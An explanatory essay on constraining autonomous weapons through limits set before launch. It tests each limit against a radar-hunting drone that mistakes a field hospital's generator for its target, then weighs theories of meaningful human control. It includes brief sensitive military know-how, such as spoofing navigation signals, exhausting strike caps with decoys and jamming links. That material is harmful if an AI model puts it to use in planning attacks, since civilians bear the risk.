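Suppose important changes occur at random in a five-kilometer square, once every ten hours on average. The chance of at least one change during a search of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−t/10), which is about 5% for 30 minutes and 45% for six hours. A square twice as wide has four times the area, so if changes are spread evenly, the chance for a 30-minute search rises to about 18%.

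Geographic limits don't prevent mistakes inside the permitted area, and they depend on accurate navigation. If an enemy feeds the drone false satellite signals, the drone may register its position as inside the area while flying over the wrong valley. Designers could have the drone compare its satellite position with camera images of the ground and stop if the two disagree.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) would also confine the weapons to situations where no civilians are present. Militaries can declare exclusion zones at sea and in the air, and SIPRI suggests barriers and warnings on land. But an army can rarely put up barriers behind enemy lines, where it would often want to send an autonomous drone.

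### Objects, never people

An autonomous weapon recognizes targets by a profile, such as a vehicle's shape, heat or radar signal. If the profiles describe only objects, the weapon never has to determine whether a person is fighting, wounded or trying to surrender, which are the decisions for which an operator's judgment matters most.

Earlier UN drafts included some form of the ICRC's stricter limit, to objects that are military by nature. The July 2026 version dropped it, and the ICRC asked governments to restore it.

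In practice, the rule limits a drone to objects that look like radars to its sensors, which may include objects that are not radars. It also doesn't protect people inside or beside the object. SIPRI adds that the legal protection of objects with civilian uses can change while their shape and heat stay the same, so a technical profile is not enough by itself.

### A cap on the number of strikes

A one-way drone can strike only once, so a cap on strikes matters mainly for swarms and for aircraft that carry several munitions. A cap can partly substitute for deactivation. If a swarm of 20 drones shares a flaw that makes them mistake tractors for missile launchers, a cap of three strikes for the whole swarm lets them destroy at most three tractors before a person reviews the results.

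The cap does not control which three objects the drones hit, and an enemy could use it up with decoys. If jamming stops the drones from communicating, they cannot keep a shared count, so the commander would have to divide the cap before launch, for example by arming only three of the drones and sending the rest to scout.

### Stopping when the link goes silent

Designers can make a drone hold fire, fly to a safe area or destroy itself if it loses contact with its operator. The mission then continues only while the link holds, so the link works like continuing consent to the mission, though not to any particular target. SIPRI suggests similar reactions when a weapon leaves its permitted area or malfunctions.

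An enemy can still disarm such a drone by jamming it, and designers must decide how long the signal can be missing before the link counts as lost. If the limit is one second, a hill that briefly blocks the signal could end the mission. If it is five minutes, the drone could attack several minutes after the operator lost the ability to stop it. Militaries often want software that does the opposite and takes over when the link fails. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as "last mile targeting."

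Self-destruction can fail too. A 1996 protocol on landmines requires at least 90% of the antipersonnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also requires a backup that disables the mine, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

### Doubtful targets and second sensors

A drone could be programmed to request approval only when its software has low confidence in a target. The same method could spare a swarm's operator most reviews. If nobody can answer the request, the drone has to leave that target alone.

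The weakness, as with the swarm, is that software can give a wrong answer with high confidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but someone then found that it was relying on the snow behind most of the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf, possibly with high confidence.

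Requiring a second sensor or program to agree addresses this more directly and partly replaces the independent information a good operator would use. Suppose each of two sensors wrongly accepts one look-alike in 100. If their errors are unrelated, both will accept only one in 10,000, but if the same feature fools both, the rate stays near one in 100. Two programs trained on the same wolf photographs might both have relied on the snow in them, so a camera and a radio receiver make a better pair than two image programs.

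The second sensor also rules out some real targets. If each sensor recognizes 90% of real targets and their misses are unrelated, only 81% will pass both checks.

### An order for a radar-hunting drone

Suppose a commander wants to use a drone to destroy a truck-mounted air-defense radar that threatens friendly aircraft. The drone has an infrared camera and a receiver that detects radar signals. Its link can carry short messages but not video, so the crew can cancel the mission but cannot see the target. The commander writes every limit into the order, plus a no-strike list of hospitals and schools.

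The order might work well over an empty hillside. But suppose a field hospital opened yesterday in a nearby warehouse, and its trailer-mounted generator has the same outline and heat as the radar truck. The radar transmits briefly, then its crew switches it off and drives away. When the drone arrives, its camera finds the generator, 300 meters from where the radar transmitted.

| Limit | What the order requires | Does it protect the generator? |
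|---|---|---|
| Area | Attack only within a five-kilometer square | No, the hospital is inside it |
| Time | Stop after 30 minutes | Only if time runs out first |
| Target type | Attack one model of radar truck, never people | No, the generator matches the profile |
| No-strike list | Stay 500 meters from listed hospitals and schools | No, the hospital is too new to be listed |
| Number | Strike once | No, but it prevents a second strike |
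| Lost link | After 60 seconds of silence, fly to open ground and self-destruct | No, the link is working |
| Low confidence | Below 95%, send the location and wait for approval | Only if the software notices a difference |
| Second sensor | Camera and receiver must agree | It depends on the timing |

Requiring the receiver to detect the radar signal from the same spot during the dive would protect the hospital generator, which doesn't transmit one, but it would also let a radar crew escape any attack by switching off. To prevent this, the commander might accept a signal from the last two minutes and from anywhere within 500 meters, but the generator would then pass both checks.

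The rule against targeting people doesn't protect the patients, some of whom may depend on ventilators. If the radar truck were parked beside the hospital, every sensor could identify it correctly and the strike could still do excessive harm.

With the message link, the crew could add the hospital to the no-strike list during the flight if the hospital reported its location and headquarters passed it on. This would partly substitute for a veto without requiring video, but only if the report arrived in time.

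### Tracking and tracing

The philosophical case for advance limits is that people can control a machine without being able to interrupt it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

Tracking means the system responds to the human reasons that matter and to the facts that bear on them. The test, adapted from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, is what the system would do if the facts were different. The commander's reason for the strike is that a radar threatens aircraft, so the drone should attack if the object is that radar and hold fire if it is a generator. With the two-minute rule, the drone attacks either way, so it fails the test.

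Limits can help a system count as under human control by keeping it away from cases it would get wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a self-driving car that cannot deal safely with cyclists but might still be under control if it had its own lane. Similarly, an exclusion zone at sea can keep fishing boats away from a weapon that cannot recognize them.

Tracing means that the system's behavior leads back to at least one person who helped design or use it. That person must be able to understand both what the system can do and that others may justly hold them responsible for the results. Suppose an engineer knows the camera confuses generators with radar trucks, but thinks choosing where to use the drone is the commander's problem. The commander accepts responsibility but believes the camera is reliable. Together they have all the required knowledge, but neither meets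 the whole condition alone. Attaching a list of known look-alikes to the order might give the commander the missing knowledge.

On this account, control doesn't require a veto, because the required understanding can come before launch. A veto also doesn't guarantee control, since an operator who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on may control very little. This view contradicts Asaro's demand for a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still conclude that the robots of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

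The theory also treats control as separate from good conduct, so a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate drone for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions. If the planners of the Zaporizhzhia strike understood and wanted what their drone would do, the drone may have been under meaningful human control. The theory would then help establish who was to blame for the three deaths, but meeting its conditions would not have prevented them.

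Applying the account to a design is harder. Veluwenkamp (2022) argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* that an ambiguity in it must be resolved first. For example, engineers would have to know whether a drone should respond to the reasons its commander actually has or to the reasons a good commander would have.

### What a commander cannot foresee

The strongest objection to advance limits is that battlefields change unpredictably. The ICRC argues that users must judge beforehand whether every possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time the weapon is active. For the radar drone, they would have to consider everything in 25 square kilometers that might match the profile within half an hour. A commander could plausibly do this for empty sea, but hardly for a town.

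Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders will manage such assessments just because a procedure requires them. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's explosive power, its ability to follow the law in the place where it would be used, the training of its operators and whether an enemy could tamper with its software.

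A commander can make it easier to predict what a weapon will encounter by shrinking the area where it operates. According to *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, awareness of the situation and control over the weapon's surroundings make prediction possible. If nobody can predict what a drone will encounter in a five-kilometer square, the commander could limit it to a 500-meter square. This is sensible, but a drone confined to so small an area will often fail to find an enemy radar that can move.

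Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that earlier human input cannot substitute for control during use, and suggests that weapons may need to operate at human speed. SIPRI reaches a similar conclusion for any attack where events could invalidate the plan, because users would need to be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon. In such attacks, limits set in advance would support a veto rather than replace it.

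Commanders can also loosen limits that they set themselves. An officer who keeps missing radars could draw a larger search area, since the US directive sets no maximum. Requiring a more senior officer to approve any search area above a fixed size would make this harder.

There is little evidence of how well these limits work. SIPRI's conclusions draw on a 2019 workshop, not field trials. Experts there discussed fictional missions on land, at sea and in the air, and no single combination of limits suited every mission. SIPRI concluded that real-time supervision might be unnecessary in some narrow cases against equipment, but would probably always be needed for weapons that target people. *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bruun, 2024) also uses scenarios to identify limits. Scenarios can reveal a missing rule, but they can't show how often a real drone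 would hit the wrong object with all the rules in place.

The ICRC's 2026 paper reports that militaries mostly use autonomous weapons against military objects in places without civilians, and that an operator supervises almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. Their record therefore cannot show whether limits on targets and locations would be enough without the operator.

Mines are the main exception, and the ICRC counts them as unsophisticated autonomous weapons. Governments first tried restrictions and precautions for antipersonnel mines, and many later banned them because the mines kept killing civilians. That experience is a good reason not to rely on advance limits for weapons that target people, but it is less relevant to a drone that searches for a radar for 30 minutes and then destroys itself.
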